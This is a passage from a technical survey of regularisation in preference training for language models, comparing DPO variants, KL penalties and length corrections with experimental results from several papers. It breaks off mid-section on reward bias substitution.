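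The penalty did not make the runs more alike. KL varied more across seeds under HyPO at both model sizes, and so did the larger model's win rate. Three seeds are too few to estimate a spread well, so this doesn't show that the penalty increases variation. One possible reason for the result is that HyPO estimates its KL gradient from two samples per prompt, which adds noise.

Even with the penalty, the policy moved far from the reference model. A typical summary from the smaller model was about 570 billion times more likely under the trained model than under the reference, a difference of about 27 nats. These summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the difference was at least half a nat per token.

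Song and colleagues report DPO at only one value of β, so it isn't clear how much of HyPO's gain they could have achieved by tuning β instead. In the 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a higher β also lowered KL, and summaries were best at intermediate KL. A fairer test would compare HyPO with DPO at the β that gives DPO its best summaries.

The summarisation runs took 4 to 5 hours on four GPUs with HyPO and 1 to 2 hours with DPO. Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO's win rates are below published results for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Unlike PPO, HyPO doesn't need a reward model or a second network to estimate future reward.

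They then trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model for five passes instead of one, again with three seeds, and measured KL on 300 validation posts. As training continued, HyPO kept the policy closer to the reference model than DPO did. This is the most direct evidence that the penalty limits drift during overtraining, but the comparison covers only KL, not summary quality.

The chat experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with one pass through UltraFeedback and updates to only the last four layers:

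| | Before preference training | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 8.10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 26.0% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 25.3% | 30.9% | 32.2% |
| Average of five academic tests | 65.07 | 65.34 | 65.51 |

On MT-Bench, HyPO avoided the drop in score that DPO caused but did not improve on the starting model. It did better than DPO on AlpacaEval, but this run also added a length penalty, so the cause is uncertain. At 0.02 per token, a 100-token difference between two samples counts as much as 2 nats of log-ratio. HyPO led DPO by 1.3 points before the correction for length and by 2.3 points after it, which is consistent with the length penalty having shortened its answers. The differences on the academic tests are too small to interpret without repeated runs.

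These 2024 experiments used very short summaries, so they do not show how well the same penalty would work on responses of several thousand tokens, where the log-ratio for the whole response is a sum of far more terms.

### Token-level control of drift

Zeng and colleagues measured drift along the stored responses instead of on fresh samples. In their sentiment experiment, the gap between drift on rejected and chosen responses kept widening under DPO. TDPO₂ kept this gap smaller and controlled drift better than TDPO₁.

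Some of this improvement is expected, since TDPO₂ directly penalises one of the quantities compared. The plot of reward against KL is more informative. Zeng and colleagues scored the models' film reviews with a separate sentiment classifier at regular intervals during training. Both versions of TDPO achieved higher reward than DPO at a similar KL, and TDPO₂ did best. Values of α above the 0.5 they chose controlled divergence more tightly but reduced reward, as described above.

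A second experiment trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data and measured accuracy relative to the dataset's chosen responses. It also sampled 25 responses to each prompt and computed their entropy, which is higher when a model's output is more varied.

| | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.43% | 3.196 |
| DPO derived from forward KL | 54.71% | 4.708 |
| TDPO₁ | 60.08% | 4.727 |
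| TDPO₂ | 67.33% | 4.915 |

Replacing reverse KL with forward KL in DPO's derivation made the output more varied but less accurate. TDPO₂ improved both variety and accuracy over DPO. The comparison leaves out the reference model, so it doesn't show whether TDPO₂ preserved the reference model's variety or exceeded it. TDPO₂'s advantage may also depend on the setting, as TDPO did worse than DPO in a separate comparison with the length-correcting method SamPO.

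### Other ways to regularise DPO

Some additions to DPO do not postpone the decline in quality. In the two-pass summarisation runs by Nguyen and colleagues, a supervised loss and a length correction did not delay DPO's peak in quality.

The same methods also had different drawbacks in chat training. The table shows results at β = 0.05 after one pass. The first two columns are win rates against the chosen responses in Anthropic's dialogue data, as judged by a reward model and by GPT-4. The last two columns are results for models trained on UltraFeedback.

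| | Reward model | GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.77% | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| DPO with supervised loss | 81.50% | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| DPO with length correction | 83.85% | 58.0% | 3.71% | 5.24 |
| χPO | 81.25% | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| DPO with importance weights | 84.60% | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

The length correction raised the win rate by 2 points when the reward model was the judge and lowered it by 13 when GPT-4 was. χPO had the best AlpacaEval score and the worst MT-Bench score. Only the importance-weighted version, which multiplies each pair's loss by a capped probability ratio, beat plain DPO in every column.

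The importance-weighted runs also show that less drift isn't always better. At β = 0.01 this method had much lower KL than the alternatives, but at β = 0.1 it had higher KL and produced better summaries. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the cap on the ratio, the setting with the highest win rate, about 92%, also had the highest KL. A strong restraint can stop training before the model has learned all it could from the preference data.

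They did not test an explicit KL penalty, which they considered computationally demanding and sensitive to its settings, so their results don't show how HyPO compares with methods that use one.

### KL penalties in reinforcement learning

Two recent reinforcement learning studies added or removed a KL penalty and got opposite results. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model QwQ-32B to write CUDA kernels, low-level programs for graphics processors. The reward depended on a kernel's correctness and speed. In longer runs, the model began to produce repetitive nonsense.

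Odd openings in the model's reasoning were an early warning of the nonsense. The reasoning normally began with "Okay," but around step 48 variants such as "Okay Amigos" became more common, and the nonsense followed about 15 steps later. Baronio and colleagues tried KL penalties with coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01. Both slowed learning, and neither made the model more stable. Limiting the size of each gradient update, together with dividing the loss by a constant instead of by each response's length, delayed the nonsense until step 100.

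In contrast, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Ring-Zero* that removing the penalty caused training to collapse. They trained models to solve mathematics problems and ran this test on a 104-billion-parameter model rather than their main trillion-parameter model. Without the penalty, the software that generated responses and the software that updated the model computed increasingly different token probabilities. Entropy collapsed and the reward eventually crashed. With the penalty, training remained stable and the reward rose steadily.

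The two setups differ in several ways that could explain this:

- **Starting model.** QwQ-32B had already been through extensive post-training, while the Ring-Zero model had only been pretrained.
- **Length of training.** The Kevin runs lasted up to about 100 steps. Ring-Zero's first stage lasted thousands, with an algorithm chosen to amplify rare tokens.
- **Strength of the penalty.** Ring-Zero's recipe uses a coefficient of 0.0001, a tenth of the smaller value in the Kevin study.
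- **Reference model.** Ring-Zero replaces the reference with the latest checkpoint every 400 steps, so its penalty limits the speed of drift more than the total distance.

Ring-Zero's penalty may also have been limiting the effects of a numerical fault. In a separate test, Tang and colleagues corrected the mismatch between the two pieces of software directly. Training remained stable with the correction but collapsed within about 800 steps without it. After fine-tuning the base model on shortened correct answers from the first stage of training, they dropped the KL penalty for the second stage because they judged that it would then only restrict exploration.

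Neither result transfers directly to DPO. Plain DPO generates no text during training, so a mismatch between generation and training software can't affect it. Such a mismatch could affect HyPO if a developer generates the samples with separate software, but only through the KL term.

In reinforcement learning, a policy that starts to write nonsense also receives low rewards, at least when the reward checks the answer, whereas in DPO the policy can become more likely to write nonsense without this showing up in any stored pair. The Kevin and Ring-Zero rewards mostly checked whether an answer was right, so moving far from the reference could bring real improvement. A finite set of human judgements gives less assurance that such a move is an improvement, so the case for a penalty is stronger in DPO than in the Kevin study.

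### Training with no reference

SimPO, a method from 2024, removes the reference model entirely. Its loss on a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w)-a(y_l)]-\gamma\big),\qquad a(y)=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and γ is a target margin. The loss compares average log-probabilities per token and asks the chosen response to lead by at least γ.

The reference model enters the DPO loss much as the margin γ enters SimPO's. It contributes one fixed number to each pair, β times the difference between its two log-probabilities, and the loss subtracts that number. For the earlier pair, with reference log-probabilities of −45 and −47, the number is 0.2 at β = 0.1. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tracked the reference's log-probability difference while training Pythia-1B with DPO and found that it stayed in a fairly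 narrow range. They suggest that a fixed margin can therefore replace part of the reference's effect. However, they plotted averages over batches, which hide much of the variation between individual pairs.

They also connect SimPO to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for being unpredictable instead of penalising it for leaving a reference. The optimal policy is then proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$, where α weights the entropy bonus. Solving for the reward and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry model gives SimPO's loss without the division by length or the margin. They add these by setting α = β/|y| and including the margin γ. The match is exact only when the two responses have the same length, because otherwise the normalising constants have different weights and don't cancel.

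An entropy bonus is a KL penalty with an unhelpful reference. For a set of $N$ possible responses,

$$H(\pi)=\log N-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform})$$

so rewarding entropy pulls the policy towards producing every possible string equally often. Almost all of those strings are gibberish.

Çağatan and Akgün tested this bonus in online reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model over-optimised at every entropy coefficient. At 10⁻⁷, good runs had a win rate of about 50% against human summaries, but so did a run without the bonus. The win rate was 50–55% with KL-penalised training and 30–35% before reinforcement learning.

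The 2.8-billion-parameter model did worse, and none of its entropy-regularised runs beat the starting model, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸. KL-penalised training worked well at a rate 20 times higher. Entropy rose in the runs that over-optimised and fell or stayed steady in the successful ones. High entropy is therefore not a reliable sign that training is going well, which is a reason for caution about the entropy figures for TDPO. Penalising entropy instead of rewarding it worked for the smaller model but was unstable for the larger one.

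A KL penalty didn't guarantee stable training either. Çağatan and Akgün compared two KL-penalised runs that differed only in the coefficient, and one produced good summaries while the other over-optimised. There was also no single safe amount of drift from the reference model, since the two entropy-regularised models ended at almost the same KL but only the larger one collapsed.

SimPO can work well offline, but Afanasyev and Iov (2026) found in *SLIME* that it sometimes left models worse than before preference training. They fine-tuned three models on a third of UltraFeedback, then trained them on the rest with each preference method. Arena-Hard compares a model's answers to difficult prompts with those of a baseline model.

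| | Before | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B, MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
| Llama3.2-3B, Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B, MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |
| Gemma3-4B, Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

Gemma's score collapsed to 0.7 with SimPO, though its MT-Bench score rose. Afanasyev and Iov attribute the collapse to likelihood displacement, which can occur under SimPO's loss just as it can under DPO's. But they report only one SimPO setting for all three models, so poor tuning may also have contributed.

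Their own method, SLIME, has no reference model and uses three other restraints. It adds a supervised loss on the chosen response, stops increasing the gap between the two responses once it reaches a fixed margin, and penalises very low probabilities for tokens in the rejected response. For a token with probability $p_t$, that last penalty is proportional to

$$\big[\log\big(1+e^{-\log p_t-1.25}\big)\big]^{2.5}$$

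This is 0.14 for a token with a probability of 50% and 179 for one with a probability of 0.01%. It discourages very low probabilities for tokens in rejected responses, whatever probabilities the original model gave those tokens.

Removing the supervised loss from SLIME lowered Gemma's MT-Bench score the most, from 6.15 to 5.21. Removing the penalty on rare tokens lowered it to 5.74. The smaller effects are hard to interpret because changing the exponent from 2.5 to 2 or 3 also lowered the score by 0.4 to 0.5, and all the runs used the same random seed. SLIME saves the memory a reference model would use but adds seven settings to tune.

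### Bounded KL and large probability ratios

Even a perfectly enforced KL limit allows enormous changes in individual probabilities, as the earlier example of a 20-nat limit showed. Song and colleagues note that a limit of $\varepsilon$ lets a response's probability rise to about $e^{\varepsilon/\pi(y\mid x)}$ times its probability under the reference. They prove a performance guarantee for an idealised HyPO that obeys a strict KL limit, but the guarantee is proportional to the largest such factor the limit allows, so it can be too loose to be useful.

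Large ratios matter because reward errors that are rare under the reference can become common under the policy. Let $e(y)$ be the error in the learned reward. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}|e(y)|\le\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e(y)^2]},\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]-1$$

The chi-squared divergence (χ²) averages the probability ratio, whereas KL averages the ratio's logarithm, so χ² reacts much more strongly to extreme values.

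In the earlier example, the reference produces a response once in 10,000 attempts, and the learned reward overrates it by 10 units. The root-mean-square error under the reference is only 0.1. If the policy moves entirely to that response, reverse KL is 9.2 nats, but chi-squared divergence is about 10,000. The bound is then 100 × 0.1 = 10, which equals the actual error under the policy.

In 2024, Huang and colleagues proposed χPO, which combines chi-squared and KL regularisation. To see the effect, write $z$ for a response's probability ratio, $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and penalise the policy by β times the sum of KL and half of χ². The reward at the optimum changes from $\beta\log z$ to

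$$r=\beta\,(z+\log z)$$

plus a constant for each prompt. With β = 0.1 and the constant set to zero, a reward of 2 corresponds to a ratio of about 485 million under KL alone and about 17 with the added term. High rewards can no longer justify enormous increases in probability.

This reward differs little from DPO's when both stored responses become less likely, because $z$ is then close to zero. For log-ratios of −7 and −15, the margin at β = 0.1 is 0.80 under both rewards. The extra term can't directly correct likelihood displacement. Like DPO, the loss uses only the stored pairs.

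The experimental evidence is mixed. In Nguyen and colleagues' runs, χPO resisted over-optimisation at β = 0.01, but at β = 0.05 it did worse than plain DPO on two of the three chat evaluations when GPT-4 was the judge. Huang and colleagues reported that χPO maintained its performance over several passes through the data while DPO deteriorated after one, but Çağatan and Akgün could not reproduce that result.

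## Why are longer responses penalised more, and what corrects it?

A KL penalty on whole responses penalises long ones more because the divergence adds up token by token, so a policy can lower its penalty by writing less. The DPO loss also adds up over tokens, but this often favours longer responses, and plain DPO tends to make models wordier. To correct these effects, developers can average over tokens, compare equal numbers of tokens or penalise length directly. Each correction has side effects, and none of them removes the length effect from both the KL penalty and the DPO loss.

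### How the penalty adds up

The KL between whole responses is, as before, the expected sum of next-token divergences along the policy's own responses. Write $k_t$ for the divergence at position $t$. No $k_t$ is negative, so an extra token never lowers the sum. If every position has the same divergence $k$, the total is $k$ times the average length. At 0.02 nats per token and λ = 0.05:

| Response length | KL, nats | λ × KL |
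|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 tokens | 20 | 1.0 |

The DPO loss starts at 0.693, so the penalty on the longer response exceeds the preference loss itself. In practice λ can be much smaller, but the ratio between the penalties on long and short responses stays the same. Song and colleagues used λ = 0.0001 on summaries of at most 53 tokens, which drifted by about 27 nats, so their penalty was 0.0027. A 1,000-token answer drifting at the same rate per token would incur a penalty of about 0.05, roughly 19 times as large.

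The sum over tokens is the correct divergence, because two models that differ slightly at every token are easier to tell apart from ten pages than from one sentence. But summing causes a problem when the policy controls the length of its own responses, since it can trade length off against everything else.

Suppose the reference stops with probability 0.001 at each position, so its responses average 1,000 tokens. Suppose also that the policy's word choice differs from the reference's by 0.02 nats per token, and that preference training keeps this difference fixed, so the policy can change only its stopping probability. If it keeps the reference's stopping probability, the KL is 20 nats. Stopping sooner adds some divergence, but the total KL is lowest when the stopping probability is about 0.021, where responses average 48 tokens and the KL is 3.0 nats.

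The preference data can counteract this. At β = 0.1, the change in stopping would lower the margin by 0.6 for a pair with a 400-token chosen response and a 100-token rejected one. If the lengths were reversed, it would raise the margin by 0.6, so the DPO loss and the penalty would both favour shorter responses. A real policy can also drift less per token instead of shortening its responses.

### The opposite effect inside DPO

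If training raises the log-probability of every token in the same pair by 0.02 nats, the log-ratios are 8 for the 400-token chosen response and 2 for the 100-token rejected one. At β = 0.1, the margin is 0.6 and the loss is 0.44. With the lengths swapped, the margin is −0.6 and the loss is 1.04. The per-token change is the same in both cases, so the difference in loss comes only from the lengths.

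The sign depends on the direction of the change. If every token becomes less likely by 0.02 nats, as can happen in likelihood displacement, the longer chosen response gets the margin of −0.6. More generally, let the average change per token be $c+d$ for the chosen response and $c-d$ for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{margin}=\beta\big[(|y_w|-|y_l|)\,c+(|y_w|+|y_l|)\,d\,\big]$$

The term in $c$ comes from the change the two responses share and is nonzero only when their lengths differ. The term in $d$ measures real separation between them but grows with their total length. At $d=0.02$, two 100-token responses have a margin of 0.4, while two 1,000-token responses have a margin of 4.0.

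*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributes DPO's verbosity to this dependence on length. The paper calls a single response's log-ratio a KL divergence, but its method changes the preference loss and adds no KL penalty. In its account, a longer chosen response gets an overestimated reward and so contributes more to the gradient. But the weight DPO puts on a pair is $\beta\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which falls as the margin rises. In the example, it is 0.035 at a margin of 0.6 and 0.065 at −0.6, so the pair with the overestimated chosen reward gets less weight.

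The number of tokens is a more plausible explanation. DPO pushes up the probability of every token in the chosen response and pushes down that of every token in the rejected one, all with the same weight. When a 400-token response is chosen over a 100-token one, DPO pushes up the probability of continuing at 300 positions that the rejected response never reached, and pushes down the probability of stopping at the hundredth token. Pairs in which the shorter response is chosen have the opposite effect. On this account, the model becomes wordier if longer responses are chosen more often.

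In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found that preferred responses were slightly longer than rejected ones in two standard datasets. Preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. Yet Pythia-2.8B models trained on these pairs with DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. The small imbalance alone doesn't obviously explain such a large increase.

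### Training on pairs sorted by length

Lu and colleagues tested the length effect by drawing two subsets of about 27,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback. The chosen response was always longer than the rejected one in the first subset and always shorter in the second. They trained Tulu2-13B, which had only undergone supervised fine-tuning, on each subset and on the full set, first with plain DPO and then with their correction, SamPO.

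SamPO randomly samples as many tokens from each response as the shorter one contains, and adds up only their log-ratios. In the 400-against-100 example, it uses 100 tokens from each response, so equal changes per token give an expected margin of zero.

The table shows average accuracy on five tests, covering school mathematics, instruction following, physical common sense, general knowledge and truthfulness. The starting model scored 49.69.

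| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response longer | 50.99 | 50.75 |
| Chosen response shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 |
| All pairs | 51.97 | 52.81 |

Plain DPO's score collapsed when it was trained on the pairs with shorter chosen responses. About two-thirds of the fall came from the instruction-following test, where accuracy dropped from 37.2% to 6.0%. SamPO prevented the collapse on the same data, so the data alone can't have caused it. But SamPO's score of 49.73 is almost identical to the starting model's, so training on those pairs brought no measurable improvement.

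The other subset is weaker evidence that overestimated rewards do harm. DPO trained on it improved on the starting model, and SamPO did no better than DPO. DPO on this subset also scored only a point lower than DPO on all the pairs, with less than half the data.

Lu and colleagues then compared SamPO with other methods on the full UltraFeedback set, using mostly the same settings for each. "Average" is the same five-test score, "AlpacaEval" is the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and "Tokens" is the average response length on that benchmark.

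| | Tulu2-13B: average | AlpacaEval | Tokens | Llama-3-8B: average | AlpacaEval | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 49.69 | 9.99% | 262 | 61.09 | 22.92% | 421 |
| DPO | 52.80 | 15.02% | 372 | 62.76 | 23.20% | 422 |
| DPO with supervised loss | 52.73 | 13.45% | 308 | 65.22 | 20.62% | 380 |
| TDPO | 51.17 | 11.45% | 290 | 61.90 | 24.57% | 408 |
| DPO with length term | 52.57 | 13.40% | 250 | 61.82 | 27.44% | 377 |
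| SimPO | 50.52 | 7.84% | 336 | 64.06 | 31.29% | 375 |
| SamPO | 52.99 | 17.60% | 339 | 64.18 | 32.01% | 375 |

SamPO had the best AlpacaEval score in both comparisons, but it was not the best at controlling length. Tulu's responses still grew by 77 tokens with SamPO, compared with 110 with DPO. Over three passes through the data, response length kept growing with DPO but stayed stable with SamPO. On Llama, plain DPO did not lengthen responses, perhaps because the model had already had extensive preference training. SamPO's gain of almost nine points there therefore can't come from correcting length growth. SimPO scored within a point of SamPO on Llama but did badly on Tulu. A public SimPO version of the Llama model, trained on different data, reached 43.4% on AlpacaEval, but its average over five tests was lower than the starting model's.

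On smaller Pythia models the pattern was more mixed. GPT-4 compared responses to 256 prompts with those of the fine-tuned starting model:

| | Dialogue: win rate | Tokens | Summaries: win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.5% | 250 | 61.0% | 54 |
| DPO with supervised loss | 86.1% | 41 | 45.7% | 41 |
| TDPO | 52.5% | 246 | 47.8% | 46 |
| SimPO | 78.9% | 15 | 33.3% | 32 |
| SamPO | 82.8% | 113 | 65.7% | 70 |

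SamPO more than halved the length of DPO's dialogue responses, but it made summaries longer. The supervised loss gave the best dialogue model and one of the worst summarisers. SimPO's dialogue responses averaged 14.77 tokens. In one case, the dataset's preferred response offered to send some links, but SimPO's model answered only "Sure!" GPT-4 still gave the model a high win rate, so the win rate alone wouldn't have revealed how short its responses were.

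In a larger test, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a model based on Qwen1.5-72B on about 480,000 preference pairs and had human annotators judge the responses. Annotators accepted 78.2% of SamPO's responses and 72.0% of DPO's, with the largest gap on logic and mathematics questions. They marked responses only as acceptable or incorrect, so the result supports SamPO's quality but provides little evidence about length.

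### Rewards on stored and new responses

In 2024, Park and colleagues computed the implicit reward of their trained models at β = 0.1. They found little or no correlation between reward and length on stored responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on responses the model had written itself. If summing over tokens inflated the rewards of long responses in general, rewards should rise with length on the stored responses too.

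They conclude that DPO exploits length outside its training data, much as an RLHF policy exploits a separate reward model. However, part of the correlation between length and implicit reward follows from how KL is calculated. On stored responses, the log-ratios can be positive or negative, and DPO raises some and lowers others. On the policy's own responses, the expected log-ratio at each token is $k_t$, which is never negative. Longer samples therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards whatever the policy has learned, even if it has drifted only towards politer wording. At 0.02 nats per token and β = 0.1, every extra 100 tokens adds about 0.2 to the average reward.

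The percentages are therefore weak evidence that training pushes the policy towards longer responses, but the finding that its responses doubled in length doesn't depend on them. The lack of correlation on stored responses also counts against Lu and colleagues' mechanism as a full explanation, at least for these models. A sizeable change per token shared by both responses in a pair would have produced a correlation there. Their experiments on sorted subsets show that the mechanism can do damage when the chosen response is always the shorter one. Ordinary datasets also include pairs in which the chosen response is longer, and the effect on the average pair is much smaller.

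Whatever its cause, the correlation matters when a developer uses the implicit reward to label new text. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a DPO-trained model generate several responses to each prompt. They labelled the response with the highest implicit reward as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected, then ran DPO again on these pairs. The chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, a skew absent from the original UltraFeedback pairs. When the researchers subtracted 0.023 from the reward for each character, the chosen responses were instead 21 characters shorter on average. Without this correction, each round of training would have carried a strong preference for length into the next.

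### Charging for length directly

Park and colleagues add a charge of α per token to the RLHF objective and repeat the derivation of DPO. Solving for the reward gives the usual β times the log-ratio, plus $\alpha|y|$ and a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt's term cancels as before when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses, but the difference in length remains, and the loss becomes

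$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)\big]+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big)$$

The extra term is a fixed number for each pair, so it changes the loss only by changing the pair's weight. At α = 0.01, a value used for dialogue, a chosen response that is 300 tokens longer adds 3.0. The logistic factor in the weight then starts at 0.05 instead of 0.5. The pair has almost no influence because, in the loss, the difference in length already accounts for the preference. If the chosen response is 300 tokens shorter, the factor starts at 0.95.

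In experiments, adding the length term brought response lengths close to those of the starting model. Win rates rose slightly for dialogue and fell slightly for summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Models trained at low β with the length term wrote responses about as long as those of plain DPO at β = 0.5, but their win rates were almost 20% higher on dialogue and almost 15% higher on summaries. They also had significantly higher KL. Average length also fell as β rose, but a higher β restrains everything else the model could learn as well.

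The training curves suggest that early growth in length hinders further learning. On the dialogue data at β = 0.1, plain DPO almost doubled the length of responses within the first tenth of a pass. Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL kept rising. With the length term, the win rate improved throughout two passes. The final model trained with this term beat plain DPO with just over half the response length and less than 40% of the KL. Shorter responses alone would account for most of that reduction in KL, because KL is summed over fewer tokens.

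The length term's main drawback is that it adds another coefficient to tune. It also discounts the evidence that people preferred a long answer, even when the prompt needs one.

### Averaging and sampling in the preference loss

Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\frac{\rho(y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\rho(y_l)}{|y_l|}\Big]\Big)$$

*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced length-normalised DPO because the variance of the log-ratio grows with length. The method still measures change from the reference model, unlike SimPO, which averages log-probabilities and has no reference model. However, its link to the RLHF objective is exact only when the two responses have the same length, as is SimPO's link to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

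The next table compares the margins that three losses give for the same changes per token:

| Chosen / rejected tokens | Change per token, nats | DPO, β = 0.1 | Length-normalised, β = 2 | SamPO, β = 0.1 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 / 100 | +0.02 / +0.02 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 / 400 | +0.02 / +0.02 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 / 100 | +0.02 / −0.02 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| 100 / 100 | +0.02 / −0.02 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
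| 1,000 / 1,000 | +0.02 / −0.02 | 4.0 | 0.08 | 4.0 |

SamPO and length normalisation both remove the part of the margin that comes from unequal lengths, but only length normalisation also removes the dependence on total length. When two responses have the same length, SamPO uses every token and is identical to DPO.

Averaging the log-ratios over tokens effectively divides β by the response length. Ahrabian and colleagues searched values from 1.0 to 3.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.5 for DPO. A normalised β of 2 corresponds to an ordinary β of about 0.017 for 120-token responses and 0.002 for 1,000-token responses, so the same setting penalises deviation from the reference model much less in long responses than in short ones. At this setting, the log-ratios of two 1,000-token responses must differ by 1,500 nats to reach a margin of 3. Under DPO at β = 0.1, 30 nats would be enough.

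In practice the method can still reduce drift. Ahrabian and colleagues trained Phi-3 Medium on safety and helpfulness data and compared the best run of each method from a search over settings. The reward-model score was almost the same for DPO and length-normalised DPO. Since KL adds up over tokens, dividing it by length helps to separate shorter responses from less drift per token:

| Best run | Mean tokens | KL, nats | KL per token |
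|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 119.8 | 55.0 | 0.46 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 100.8 | 40.7 | 0.40 |
| SimPO | 92.4 | 43.6 | 0.47 |

Somewhat more than half of the normalised method's 26% reduction in KL comes from shorter responses, and the rest from staying closer to the reference at each token. SimPO's lower KL comes entirely from shorter responses. DPO was more sensitive to its settings, and its performance dropped sharply between its best run and the run at the 75th percentile.

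Responses can still get longer under length-normalised DPO. In *Limite 1B* (2026), Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues used this method with β = 5 to train a one-billion-parameter mathematics model, so that the loss would favour neither shorter nor longer responses. They made one pass of 140 updates, with chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Afterwards, the model's responses were longer on all seven mathematics benchmarks, by 19% to 59%. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a competition for school students, the average response grew from 27,725 tokens to 35,506.

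At least some of the extra length was useful. With responses capped at 61,440 tokens, accuracy fell on four of the seven benchmarks, but with a cap about twice as high it rose on all seven, by 4 to 9 percentage points. The model seems to have benefited from reasoning longer and to have been cut off under the lower cap. Normalisation removes a bias from the loss, but the policy can still learn from the chosen responses that longer reasoning works. Prignano and colleagues did not compare their method with ordinary DPO, so responses might have grown even more without normalisation.

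Averaging also hides variation between tokens, which is why Lu and colleagues prefer sampling. A large drop on one decisive token, such as a wrong digit, may barely change the average of a 400-token response. But if the other response has 100 tokens, SamPO leaves that token out three times in four. Its expected margin is the difference between the two averages multiplied by the shorter length, so it differs from averaging only in its added noise and its scale.

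Lu and colleagues also tried averaging on Tulu, multiplying the difference between the averages by the mean length of the two responses. In the margin formula above, this removes the term in $c$ and leaves the term in $d$ intact, as an ideal correction seemingly should, but it scored 14.5% on AlpacaEval, below both SamPO (17.6%) and DPO (15.0%). Either the random sampling helps, perhaps as a regulariser, or SamPO gains from giving pairs of unequal length smaller margins. The comparison changes both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

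### Averaging the KL penalty

These changes to the preference loss don't affect an explicit KL penalty, which still adds up over the policy's own responses. The obvious remedy is to divide each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, so that the 50-token and 1,000-token responses at the start of this section both receive a penalty of 0.02 × λ. A developer would then have to raise λ by a large factor to keep the penalty as strong overall. Some character-training recipes use a per-token penalty.

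The average log-ratio per token isn't a divergence and can be negative. Suppose the reference writes a 50-token response half the time and a 500-token response the other half, and the policy moves to 10% and 90%. The log-ratios are −1.61 and 0.59. Dividing by length shrinks the positive one ten times as much, so the average over the policy's responses is −0.002, while the true KL is 0.37 nats. Minimising this average would therefore reward a shift towards long responses. The stop-gradient in HyPO's code omits the part of the gradient that causes this, and in this example the update still pulls the policy back to the reference. Averaging exact next-token divergences also avoids negative values.

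The policy can still lower the average penalty per token by changing the length of its response. If a response accumulates 20 nats over 100 tokens, adding 300 tokens on which the two models agree cuts the average from 0.2 nats to 0.05. Stopping early lowers the average when the drift comes late. If the first 100 tokens contribute 0.01 nats each and the next 300 contribute 0.05 each, stopping after 100 cuts the average from 0.04 to 0.01. Averaging therefore stops the penalty from growing automatically with length, but it leaves incentives to lengthen or shorten a response depending on where the drift occurs. Dividing every response's total penalty by the same constant avoids these incentives, but it only rescales λ, so longer responses are still penalised more.

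KL per response, KL per token and mean length are therefore all worth logging on fresh samples. If KL per response falls while KL per token stays the same, the policy's responses have become shorter, but the policy is no closer to its reference.

### When pressure moves to another bias

A length correction can shorten responses as intended and still make the model worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to each prompt against one another. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, with four random seeds per setting.

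| | No length charge | Highest charge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Mean confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
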